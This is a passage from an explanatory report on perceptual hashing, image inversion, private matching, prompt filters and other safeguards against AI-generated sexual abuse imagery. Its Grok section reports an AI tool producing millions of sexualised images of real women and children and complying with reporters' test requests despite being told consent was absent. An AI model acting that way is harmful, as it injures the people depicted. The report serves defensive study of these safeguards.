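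That control is hard to keep if the function runs on users' own devices, as Apple planned for NeuralHash. Madden and colleagues say Apple has changed the algorithm since outsiders extracted the first version, and has kept the new details confidential. But anyone willing to take the software apart could still extract a function that is on every device. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from finding weaknesses before attackers do.

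Human review protects people from forged matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise treating a match as a candidate that someone must still confirm. A reviewer who sees a harmless portrait can dismiss the match, however close the hashes are. Review doesn't help the victims of evasion, because a picture that the system misses never reaches a reviewer.

An attacker can still waste reviewers' time with forged matches. A service could check each match with a second function of a different design, so a forgery would have to fool both. If it dropped every picture that failed the second check, it would also lose some real altered copies. It could avoid that loss by using the second result only to decide which matches people see first, but the forgeries would stay in the queue.

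### Whether any guarantee covers generative edits

The guarantees from CertPHash and DualShield cover any change within a size limit, however it was made. They would cover a generative edit that stayed within that limit, but few useful edits would be small enough. A new background or a different pose changes many pixels by large amounts.

Even a reconstruction made without any instruction might fall outside, because encoding and decoding alone introduce pixel errors. CertPHash shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which would average out much of that error, so some faithful reconstructions could qualify. Neither study tested this. Sun and colleagues included pictures made by Stable Diffusion as originals to attack, not as edited copies of other pictures.

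A wider guarantee would first need a definition of which edits should still match. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because a small local edit can remove whatever made a picture illegal, while a complete change of style can leave the abuse plainly visible. No useful function could guarantee a match after every possible generative edit, because a model can turn any picture into any other, and the function would have to match every picture to every other.

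## Can an image be reconstructed from its hash?

An inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct an image from its hash or fingerprint. Generative models can recover rough features, such as hair colour, the shape of a face or the layout of a scene. In published tests, they have rarely recovered enough to identify the exact picture. The harm a rough reconstruction could do depends on who holds the hash and what the picture shows.

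The question matters most to people who report their own intimate images. StopNCII, run by the charity SWGfL, is for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down is for people who were under 18 in the picture. Both services receive only the hash. NCMEC promises users that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values shared with NCMEC", and SWGfL calls StopNCII "privacy-preserving".

Take It Down shares its hashes with participating platforms (NCMEC, 2026). According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the service sends each hash to its partner companies, and to new partners as they join. Users can withdraw a case, but the companies may keep acting on hashes they have already received. To obtain the hashes, an attacker would therefore need access to only one of these companies, as an employee or an intruder.

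Neither service requires a name, so a stolen hash doesn't reveal whose picture it came from. The attacker would have to learn that from the reconstruction or from something he already knew.

### What generative models recovered

A PDQ hash has 256 bits, while an uncompressed colour thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels has 98,304, so a vast number of different pictures share each hash. No program can work out from the hash alone which picture was the original. But the hash rules out most pictures, and a generative model can fill in the missing details with ones typical of that kind of picture. A viewer can't tell which details came from the hash and which came from the model.

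In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues tested aHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. They chose PDQ because they had inspected Take It Down's website and found that it used PDQ. StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs. The test pictures were all celebrity portraits from a public dataset.

With modest computing resources, the researchers produced portraits that showed the right hair colour and length, the shape of the face and some of the background. They judged by eye that the reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes were the best, perhaps because those hashes are the longest. They concluded that services should guard hashes almost as carefully as the pictures, and called NCMEC's promise "fundamentally wrong". They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 but received no reply.

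Their numerical results are weaker than the example pictures suggest. They hashed each reconstruction and its original with the same function and counted the share of bits that agreed. For portraits reconstructed from PDQ codes, the average was 66% with aHash, 60% with NeuralHash and 55% with PDQ. They interpret a score of about 50% as recovering half of the picture's features, but two unrelated PDQ codes also agree in about half their bits. The aHash figure needs a baseline too, because celebrity portraits have much the same layout, and the aHash codes of two different portraits probably agree in more than half their bits.

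Even the best reconstruction from any of the four functions had a PDQ code that differed from the original's in 70 of 256 bits, far outside the suggested match threshold of 30. A model that made full use of a PDQ code would produce a picture with nearly the same code. This model didn't, so a better one might recover more, and the result doesn't prove that PDQ is safe.

*Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports using a diffusion model to reconstruct high-quality pictures from neural hashes designed for image search, which are not the hashes that removal services use. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that rough shapes can be recovered from a PhotoDNA hash, contrary to its designer's claim. A sharper picture isn't necessarily more accurate, because a good generator can draw a convincing face that belongs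 to nobody in the original or that happens to resemble the wrong person.

### Why other researchers judged the hashes resistant

Madden and colleagues also tried to invert PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and concluded that all three protect privacy well enough. They used handwritten digits, celebrity portraits from the same dataset, and varied photographs. They failed to reconstruct anything useful from the varied photographs' hashes, even after converting the pictures to black and white to make the task easier.

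Madden and colleagues had some success reconstructing digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, PhotoDNA reconstructions averaged 0.79 for digits, 0.57 for faces and 0.41 for varied photographs. PDQ reconstructions averaged 0.44 for faces and 0.26 for varied photographs. Madden and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the pictures are to one another. Every portrait has eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the same places, so a model can draw a plausible face using little information from the hash. Even in the best case, they could not match a reconstructed face to the real person.

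Hawkes and colleagues count a reconstruction as a success if it shows features such as long dark hair and a round face, whereas Madden and colleagues ask whether it identifies the person. A reconstruction can meet the first standard without meeting the second, so the two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do.

Intimate images probably fall between the two kinds of test data. They share a subject, but their pose, framing and lighting vary much more than in celebrity portraits. Hawkes and colleagues expect their attack to work on whole bodies because generative models draw bodies well. They left that test for future work, and a model that draws bodies well may not be able to recover a particular one from its hash.

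### Recognising a picture and identifying it

A reconstruction is recognisable if a viewer can tell something true about the original from it. It identifies the original if it resembles that picture more than any other in a given collection. The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both on product photographs.

The researchers trained a decoder, a network that turns a fingerprint back into a picture, on the fingerprints of other products. They used it to produce a small thumbnail for each of 5,000 registered photographs. Thumbnails made from the neural fingerprints were recognisable in colour, layout and type of object. Those from DINOv2-S averaged 0.18 on a scale of visible difference where 0 means none, compared with 0.54 for simply guessing the average of all the pictures.

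The researchers then searched the 5,000 photographs with each thumbnail. The right photograph ranked first for 1.9% of thumbnails made from OpenCLIP fingerprints, 1.7% for DINOv2-S, 0.9% for SSCD and 0.2% for PDQ. Guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time, or once in 5,000 attempts, so even PDQ, with about ten correct matches out of 5,000, did about ten times better than chance.

The percentages are low partly because the collection contains many similar images. A thumbnail may clearly show a brown sofa on a white background without revealing which of forty brown sofas it is. The collection's size also matters. If an attacker already suspected that a hash came from one of five acquaintances, hair colour and length might be enough to rule out three of them. An identification rate measured among thousands of strangers is of little use for estimating the risk in that case.

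Nobody has yet measured how often people who know a victim would recognise her from a reconstruction. That would be the most relevant test for a removal service, and it could use ordinary photographs from volunteers.

Hawkes and colleagues advise submitting a picture's hash only if the picture is already online or there are serious reasons to expect it soon, while StopNCII encourages anyone who is worried about a picture to open a case. Both positions support submitting a hash when someone is being blackmailed, because the threat is a serious reason and publication of the picture would do far more harm than a rogue employee obtaining a blurred likeness from the hash. They differ over people who have no particular threat in mind, for whom the benefit is less certain and who can't withdraw a hash once platforms have it.

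### Comparing hashes without revealing them

Hawkes and colleagues propose keeping the hashes secret even from the platforms. Their proposal uses private set intersection, a kind of cryptographic protocol in which two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. If *X* is the set of hashes that users have reported and *Y* the set of hashes of everything on a platform, the platform learns only

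*X* ∩ *Y*.

When a hash matches an uploaded picture, the platform already has the picture and learns nothing about it from the hash. The hashes of pictures that nobody has uploaded stay hidden, and those belong to people who reported early as a precaution.

Ordinary protocols of this kind find only identical entries, but perceptual hashing depends on near matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) explains that Apple's 2021 design looked for identical NeuralHash codes because its protocol could compute only exact intersections. The same paper found that a looser threshold would have caught more altered copies.

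A fuzzy protocol has to test the distance between hashes directly, so that the platform learns only which of its hashes are within the match threshold of a reported one. A service can't list every matching hash instead, because at a threshold of 30 bits each PDQ hash has more than 10^38 possible matches.

*Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) describes a protocol of this type that Kulshrestha and Mayer designed for PDQ. A user's device fetches a small group of candidate hashes from the server without revealing which group it wants. The two sides then check whether any candidate is close enough to the user's hash, without showing each other their hashes. The paper concludes that no existing approach is satisfactory, including those based on secure protocols.

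Speed remains the main obstacle. Hawkes and colleagues note that a company like Instagram stores billions of pictures, while users report comparatively few. Some cryptographic protocols suit lists of such unequal size, and others hand part of the work to a third party such as NCMEC. Hawkes and colleagues knew of none that did both, and planned to build one. In June 2026, *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* still called the efficiency of fuzzy protocols unsatisfactory, both in theory and in measured running time.

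Many of these protocols also assume that both sides follow the rules. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes a private near-match check for malware that is designed to catch a user who submits a false hash, by computing the hash inside the encrypted calculation. For an email attachment of average size, the most direct way of doing this took 231 times as long as the paper's improved method. For a removal service, a dishonest platform is a greater risk than a dishonest user, because the platform would be the one trying to learn other people's hashes.

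Adding noise to the hashes would be much simpler. Madden and colleagues tested random bit changes against inversion as well as evasion. In their example portraits, changing a tenth of the bits made the reconstruction visibly different from the original. Their averages for varied photographs don't show the same benefit. The structural similarity of PhotoDNA reconstructions stayed at 0.41 with a tenth of the bits changed and fell to 0.26 with a fifth. But changing a fifth of PDQ's bits would put even an exact copy outside the suggested threshold for a match.

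### Fingerprints that depend on a secret key

A keyed fingerprint is a code that nobody can compute without a secret number. The benchmark's version, which failed to stop evasion, is the DINOv2-S code with secret random planes. It is 256 bits long, the same as a PDQ code.

A decoder trained with the right key identified 0.8% of the 5,000 photographs, about half the rate for the full DINOv2-S fingerprint. A decoder trained with a different key produced little more than the average picture and identified photographs no more often than chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the code can't be inverted. They tested one kind of decoder, and an attacker might find another approach.

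The key also has to stay secret, which is easier for systems such as provenance registries that can compute every fingerprint on their own servers. The standard that the benchmark addresses stores the fingerprint in the picture's file, where anyone can read it. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise registries to keep the raw fingerprints on their servers and publish only keyed codes or identifiers that carry no information about the picture.

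A removal service can't easily do the same. The user's device computes the hash, so it would need the key, and anyone who visited the website could extract the key. Every platform would also need the key to compute comparable codes for its uploads, but the key is meant to protect against rogue platform employees, among others. A further protocol could let devices and platforms obtain keyed codes without having access to the key, but it would bring back some of the overhead of secure matching.

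### More robust fingerprints can reveal more

Some leakage is unavoidable. A code that can tell ten million pictures apart has to contain at least 24 bits of information about each one, since 23 bits allow only about 8.4 million different codes. Whatever lets a fingerprint recognise a heavily edited picture is also available to a decoder. Kazempourradi and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the two properties on the same kind of photographs:

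| Fingerprint | Altered copies detected | Originals identified from reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 71.2% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 1.7% |
| Keyed DINOv2-S, key known | 51.9% | 0.8% |
| Keyed DINOv2-S, key unknown | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 35.6% | 1.9% |

All three neural fingerprints reveal more than PDQ. SSCD and DINOv2-S also detect more copies than PDQ, while OpenCLIP reveals the most and detects the fewest. SSCD detects more copies than DINOv2-S and reveals about half as much. Leakage therefore doesn't rise in fixed proportion to robustness, and a designer has some room to improve one without worsening the other. Length alone doesn't determine leakage either, since the keyed code is as short as PDQ's but reveals four times as much to someone who has the key.

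The type of information a fingerprint reveals matters as much as the amount. Anyone who obtains a removal service's list already knows that the pictures on it are intimate, so a fingerprint that reveals only the general subject tells them little more. Revealing a face, a tattoo or a familiar bedroom is far more damaging. Those features are also the most likely to remain when a generative edit changes the pose, viewpoint and lighting. A fingerprint that could still match a victim's picture after such an edit would therefore have to record some of what she most wants to keep private.

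## Why does a filter on text prompts leave uploaded images unchecked?

A prompt filter uses only the text of a request to determine whether the model may answer, but an editing request also includes an image. The best time for an image-editing service to check that image is when it is uploaded, before any model has changed it. A platform that searches for edited copies of listed images can check them only after the edit, when much of what a fingerprint needs may be gone.

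### What the instruction leaves out

The other input is the picture. If *u* is the instruction and *x* the picture, the model *G* produces an output

*y* = *G*(*u*, *x*),

while a prompt filter computes its decision from *u* alone. Two people who send the same instruction with different pictures therefore get the same decision. Sharpening a blurred photograph is routine if it shows a birthday party and a serious crime if it shows the abuse of a child. The filter must be wrong about one of these requests. Better training can't fix that, because the information that separates them never reaches the filter.

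Suppose 10,000 people send the same instruction, and 50 of them attach an image that makes the request abusive. A text filter that allows the instruction misses all 50 abusive requests, while one that blocks it also rejects 9,950 harmless ones.

In the example of the blurred photograph, the picture itself is harmful. In other cases, the picture and the prompt can be harmful only in combination. A holiday photograph of a colleague is harmless, and so is a prompt to change the clothes in a picture, which clothing retailers do every day. Together they can produce a sexualised image of someone who never agreed to it.

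The problem is smaller for a model that makes pictures from text alone, because the filter receives the same input as the model. An editing model also receives an image, which a text filter doesn't check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists taking images as inputs and transforming them among the abilities of the image generator the company introduced in March 2025.

Consent is even harder to check, because neither the prompt nor the image shows whether the person pictured has agreed to the edit. A swimwear model retouching her own portfolio and a stranger using her photograph can upload identical files. A service therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as refusing sexualised edits of any real person, but this also prevents some adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves. Consent is irrelevant for children, but the service then has to estimate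 age from the image.

### Where a check can sit

| Place of the check | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction text | Openly abusive wording, names of people | Everything in the picture |
| Uploaded image | Known material, through a hash list; probable new abuse images, through a classifier | What the user wants done to a harmless picture |
| Instruction and image together | Most of what the request is meant to produce | Consent; whatever the model adds unasked |
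| Output | What the model actually made | Consent; often whether the person is real |
| Account history | Repeated refusals, patterns across many requests | A first offence; activity on other accounts |

A classifier is a program that estimates whether a picture belongs to a category, such as sexual content or probable CSAM. It can flag a picture that is not on any hash list, but it is wrong more often than a close hash match.

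Checking the output catches harmful images produced by harmless requests. But by then the service has already created the image on its own computers, even if no user ever sees it. Refusing the request beforehand avoids that. An output check also works better when it includes the upload, since the finished picture alone may not show whether the person in it is real.

A second check helps less if it fails on the same requests as the first. In the October 2026 benchmark, the watermarks and fingerprints tended to fail on the same copies. Two checks built on the same model may also fail on the same requests.

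### What hash matching at upload adds

Matching uploads against a hash list stops known material from being used as the input to an edit. The service checks each upload before its own model changes it, so in most cases the upload differs from the listed original only through ordinary alterations such as compression and cropping.

Refusing one upload can also prevent many later misses, because a person could turn a single listed image into any number of edited ones. Each might be new material that a reviewer would have to find, assess and list separately.

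OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, includes PDQ among its recommended matching technologies and points to hash lists from NCMEC and the IWF's Image Intercept. NCMEC's lists include one for AI-generated CSAM, so a fabricated image can become known material once someone confirms it. For new material, the guide suggests classifiers, including Safer, from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images by how urgently they need human review.

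False matches are still a problem, but declining an innocent user's edit harms them much less than reporting them to the police. A service could therefore use a looser matching threshold for declining edits than for choosing which matches to investigate.

However, hash matching can't flag an ordinary photograph of a real person. The photograph isn't on any hash list, and shouldn't be, because its content is legal. A classifier that checks uploads for abuse should also pass it. The misuse can be detected only from the request as a whole or from the output.

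This is a common form of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from August 2026, reports that hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves described it as faked or manipulated. A hash can help stop further copies of such an image, but only after a reviewer has confirmed it, which is too late to stop anyone from making the first one.

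### Grok on X

The best-documented public case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social media platform X could publicly ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. From late December 2025, users sent it large numbers of requests to sexualise photographs of real women and children. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, these were ordinary photos posted online.

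In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

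The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, estimated 65%, or just over three million images. Its estimate also included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the two figures are compatible. Both describe Grok's outputs, and neither shows how many of the images began as somebody's photograph and how many Grok made from text alone.

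The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count was only 101, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all of these images CSAM, but some may not legally qualify because the Center's definition of a sexualised image is broader than many legal definitions.

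AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of about 20,000 images showed a person whom a Google model estimated to be 18 or younger. That figure includes images that were not sexualised, so it can't be compared directly with the Center's 0.5%.

A better prompt filter could probably have prevented much of this. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, describes the requests as simple, and many stated their purpose openly. The case is therefore stronger evidence of weak or missing safeguards than of the limits of text filters. It does show the limit of hash lists, because checking uploads against them would have let almost all of these photographs through.

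Vergnolle argues that X left this gap because it never treated Grok as a risk. The European Union requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, but anyone can check the published risk reports.

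### What X changed

On 8 January 2026, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. This account-level control makes anonymous misuse harder but doesn't check what paying users upload or ask for.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. To apply this rule, the service has to check both whether the picture shows a real person and what the instruction would do to it. X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. SWGfL, the charity that runs StopNCII, welcomed any reduction in harm but objected that protection was still arriving after the abuse.

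Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored the kinds of requests X had named, but still fulfilled some milder ones. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters then tested the chatbot, and that it still produced such images even after they warned that the people shown did not consent. According to Particle.news' summary, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later round. With so few requests, the drop could easily be chance. The reporters also chose requests to probe the safeguards, so the percentages don't estimate how often Grok complied with abusive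 requests in general.

In these results, Grok often complied even though the text included the most important fact, the lack of consent. This is a different weakness from the one in prompt filters, and more checkpoints would not fix it, because Grok already had the information it failed to act on.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters findings, Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume. But enforcement may have been uneven. Particle.news also cites observations by the news site MediaNama that some paying accounts could still get such edits on X.

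In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Hosting these images is a separate failure from generating them, because an image made before the new limits can stay online after they take effect. Hash matching suits this failure best, since a service can hash an image it has removed and look for other copies.

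### Where Ofcom's investigation stands

Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X did enough to assess the risk of illegal images, prevent users from encountering them and remove them quickly.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case is still open but now covers only X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also been examining X's duties to protect children from pornography, and identified that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted material under specific conditions. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making findings and may return to it.

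If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

The standalone Grok service is largely outside the case. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not generally cover images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Even for pornographic images, the duty it described was to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. X's January limits did not cover Grok's private app and website either.

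Other authorities have wider reach. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating in February how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, including whether it had appropriate safeguards. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not finished it when Vergnolle wrote in December.

### What other developers check

OpenAI describes checks at every place in the table. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card (a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards), the sequence is:

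1. Classifiers assess the request before it goes to the image model, and the service refuses requests that break the rules.
2. A second system, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures. If either breaks the rules, the model generates nothing.
3. The monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the card for a later version, reports that this version still checks both input and output. It describes the monitor as a multimodal model, one that processes both text and pictures, trained to reason about the intent of a request. Such a model can consider the instruction and the photograph together, which a prompt filter can't. The same monitor checks inputs and outputs, so it could repeat a misjudgement, although the finished picture gives it new evidence. OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6.

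OpenAI uses blocklists from partners such as the IWF for known CSAM, alongside Thorn's Safer classifier and human review. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company also reports attempts to upload CSAM.

Account history is more complicated when another company's app passes requests to OpenAI, because all of the app's users may appear as one customer. In its *CSAM guidance*, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user, such as a hashed email address, so that it can trace repeated misuse to one person without blocking the app's other users. This hash represents the email address, not an image. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation* that a team also looks for banned users who return under new accounts.

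For its Gemini 3 Pro Image model, Google DeepMind lists safeguards before release that include filtering the training data, evaluations that cover child safety, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output. Every image also has an invisible watermark, SynthID, which can later show that Google's AI made or edited it but doesn't prevent anyone from making a fake.

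Runway, which makes image and video generation tools, says it considers child safety at every level, from developing a model to what users generate. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) says this approach closely follows Thorn's published principles for AI developers.

These are all companies' descriptions of their own safeguards, and they don't show how often the safeguards work. The Reuters test offers a little independent evidence, because systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused requests comparable to those Grok fulfilled. This suggests that refusing them was technically feasible in early 2026. It doesn't establish which safeguard was responsible, since a model can also be trained to decline requests without a separate filter. A few dozen requests are also far too few to reveal a miss rate of, say, one in a thousand, which would still let through thousands of abusive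 images at the volume Grok handled in its nine days.

### Models on a user's own machine

Every check in the table depends on a company running the model. Several capable editing models are open, including Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit, and anyone can download one and run it at home. No company then receives the instruction, the photograph or the result, and there is no account to suspend. The software may come with a filter, but the user controls it.

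The developer of an open model can still act before release by removing abuse material from the training data. OpenAI does this so that its models do not develop the ability to produce more. After the model is downloaded, the next chance to check comes when someone uploads the finished picture to a platform.

By then the platform has only the edited version. If the original was on a hash list, a match depends entirely on what the edit left intact. A hosted editor could have made an easier comparison by checking the original at upload, so fingerprints' ability to survive generative edits matters most for pictures edited on private machines. If the original was an ordinary photograph, the platform needs a classifier, a report from the victim or a human reviewer to identify the edited version.

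### Protecting photographs before posting

Another approach, called protective perturbation, puts the safeguard in the photograph itself, so it would stay with the image even on a private machine. Before posting the photograph, the owner makes faint changes to its pixels that disrupt an editing model that later receives it.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, developed a version for recent editors that rely on a vision-language model, a network that processes a picture and a text together. In these editors, the vision-language model converts the photograph and the instruction into lists of numbers that guide the image generator. DiE-VL changes the photograph so that those numbers come out wrong. In simplified form, it looks for the change *δ* that minimises

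average of sim(*F*(*T*(*x* + *δ*), *a*), *F*(*x*, *a*)), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*.

Here *x* is the original photograph, *F* the vision-language model, *a* the accompanying text, and *T* a possible compression or resizing. "Sim" measures how similar the two lists of numbers are. The average covers many instructions, image sizes and kinds of processing because the owner can't know what will happen to the picture. The program also focuses on the texts for which the protection is still weakest.

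Zhao and colleagues tested 100 protected pictures on 200 editing tasks, with instructions they had not used to build the protection. With DiE-VL, the edited pictures followed the instructions 80.7% less closely than with the strongest earlier method for Step1X-Edit, and 71.6% less closely for Qwen-Image-Edit. DiE-VL also outperformed the earlier methods after compression or resizing, which markedly weakened those methods.

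The percentages are relative, so they don't give the share of edits that failed. If an edit of a photograph protected by the earlier method scored 5 out of 10 for following the instruction, a 71.6% reduction would lower the score to 1.4. The researchers also count a corrupted output as a success. That makes sense for a misleading news picture, but a distorted sexualised image can still humiliate someone if her face is recognisable. It may well be, because these editors also send the photograph to the image generator through a separate encoder, which DiE-VL does not target.

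The method assumes that the editors share one vision-language model and that the person protecting the picture has access to it. Transfer between two such editors is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the protection would work against a commercial service whose model is secret. The protection on a posted photograph also stays the same, while editing models change every few months and people can keep trying to defeat it.

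Protective perturbation could still make casual misuse harder, particularly if a platform or a phone's camera app applied it automatically. Otherwise, the people at risk would have to treat every photograph themselves before posting it. They can't treat photographs that are already online or that their friends post, and a single unprotected picture is enough for an edit.

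## What do hash lists still catch in practice, and what do the rules now require?

Hash lists still catch further copies of pictures that someone has already found and listed, whether a camera or a generative model made them. Since 30 September 2026, British rules have called on many services to use hash lists to look for intimate images. The rules let each service decide how closely a copy must match, and they set no limit on how many altered copies it may miss.

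### Recirculated, edited and new images

Hash lists most easily catch listed pictures that people save and upload again. Compression and resizing barely change a picture's hash, so PDQ and PhotoDNA match most such copies.

Whether an edited version of a listed picture matches depends on what the edit preserves. In the tests on edited images, the original was often still the closest entry but fell outside a strict threshold. If a service misses the edited version and someone later reports it, a reviewer can add its hash to the list as a separate entry.

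Hash lists can't match a wholly new picture, whether it is synthetic or a photograph. Once a reviewer has confirmed a synthetic picture and it is on a list, such as NCMEC's for AI-generated CSAM, its copies are as easy to find as those of any other listed picture. StopNCII also accepts fabricated images, as David Wright, head of the charity behind it, notes in a September announcement from Ofcom (2026).

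Listing a synthetic image helps more when people keep reposting it. One entry can stop nearly all of the later uploads if 500 people post the same image, but if a model makes 500 different images and each appears once, listing them afterwards stops no uploads. Generative models therefore make hash lists less useful even when matching works perfectly, because offenders who can easily make new images have less need to recirculate old ones.

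### What the figures on AI-generated images count

IWF analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports both figures and adds that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The 40% rise compares six months with twelve, and the average monthly count was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

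The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's coverage. The number of AI videos has grown even faster. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, often including real, recognisable victims.

IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 AI images and videos, about 1.6% of the 514,831 images and videos that IWF analysts assessed that year. The report describes AI material as still a relatively small part of all reports.

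These figures count only what analysts found and confirmed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that they depend partly on where analysts looked and what the public reported, so they don't measure the total amount in circulation. A change in search effort could explain some of the growth in videos, but hardly a rise from 13 to 3,440, especially since open video models became much more widely available in 2025.

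The counts may also be too low, because analysts first have to recognise that a picture is synthetic. They used to rely partly on an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this was no longer a dependable sign in 2025. Hash matching doesn't require telling synthetic images from photographs, but police need to know the difference because a photograph may show a child who is still in danger.

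Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of nude or sexual imagery that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The count also leaves out pictures that children don't know about or aren't willing to report.

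Technology companies can report to NCMEC only the abuse material that their software detects or that someone brings to their attention. A company's total therefore rises when it searches more thoroughly, even if its users share no more abuse material than before.

### Why matches can't reveal misses

If a service confirms *M* matches and misses *m* copies of listed images, the share it catches is

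*M* / (*M* + *m*).

The service can read *M* from its records but not *m*, which consists of pictures its software did not flag. IWF's Image Intercept produced 16,339 confirmed matches in 2025. That total would be the same whether the tool caught 90% of the listed copies that passed through it and missed about 1,800, or caught half and missed 16,339.

Trends are just as ambiguous, because a fall in matches could mean that people were sharing fewer listed images or altering more of them before uploading.

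To find missed copies, someone has to look at pictures that the software did not flag. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises services to do this through user reports, complaints and stratified sampling (separate samples from different parts of the service). A random sample would be inefficient. If one upload in 100,000 were a missed copy, a sample of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of containing any.

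The guidance also counts a missed picture as a false negative only if it is one that the technology "was intended to detect under its current configuration". On a literal reading, a service that never set up its system to recognise heavily edited copies need not count missed ones as false negatives. Its records could then show good performance while edited copies kept circulating.

Even a service that wanted to count heavily edited copies of listed pictures would have trouble, because hashes alone can't show whether a reported picture is such a copy or a new picture. Only someone with the original could tell, and for StopNCII that is the person who submitted the hash.

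### Classifiers for new material

Services use classifiers to look for abuse images that aren't on any hash list. Engineers train a classifier on pictures that reviewers have labelled, some showing abuse and others that are legal but could be mistaken for it, such as adult pornography or ordinary family photographs. The classifier learns which visual features separate the two groups and gives each new picture a score. The service chooses a cut-off, and blocks pictures that score above it or sends them to a reviewer.

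A classifier's score doesn't depend on resemblance to any particular listed image, so it can also flag an edited copy that hash matching has missed, provided the copy still looks like abuse. This makes a classifier the natural second check for such copies, though it can't identify the original they came from.

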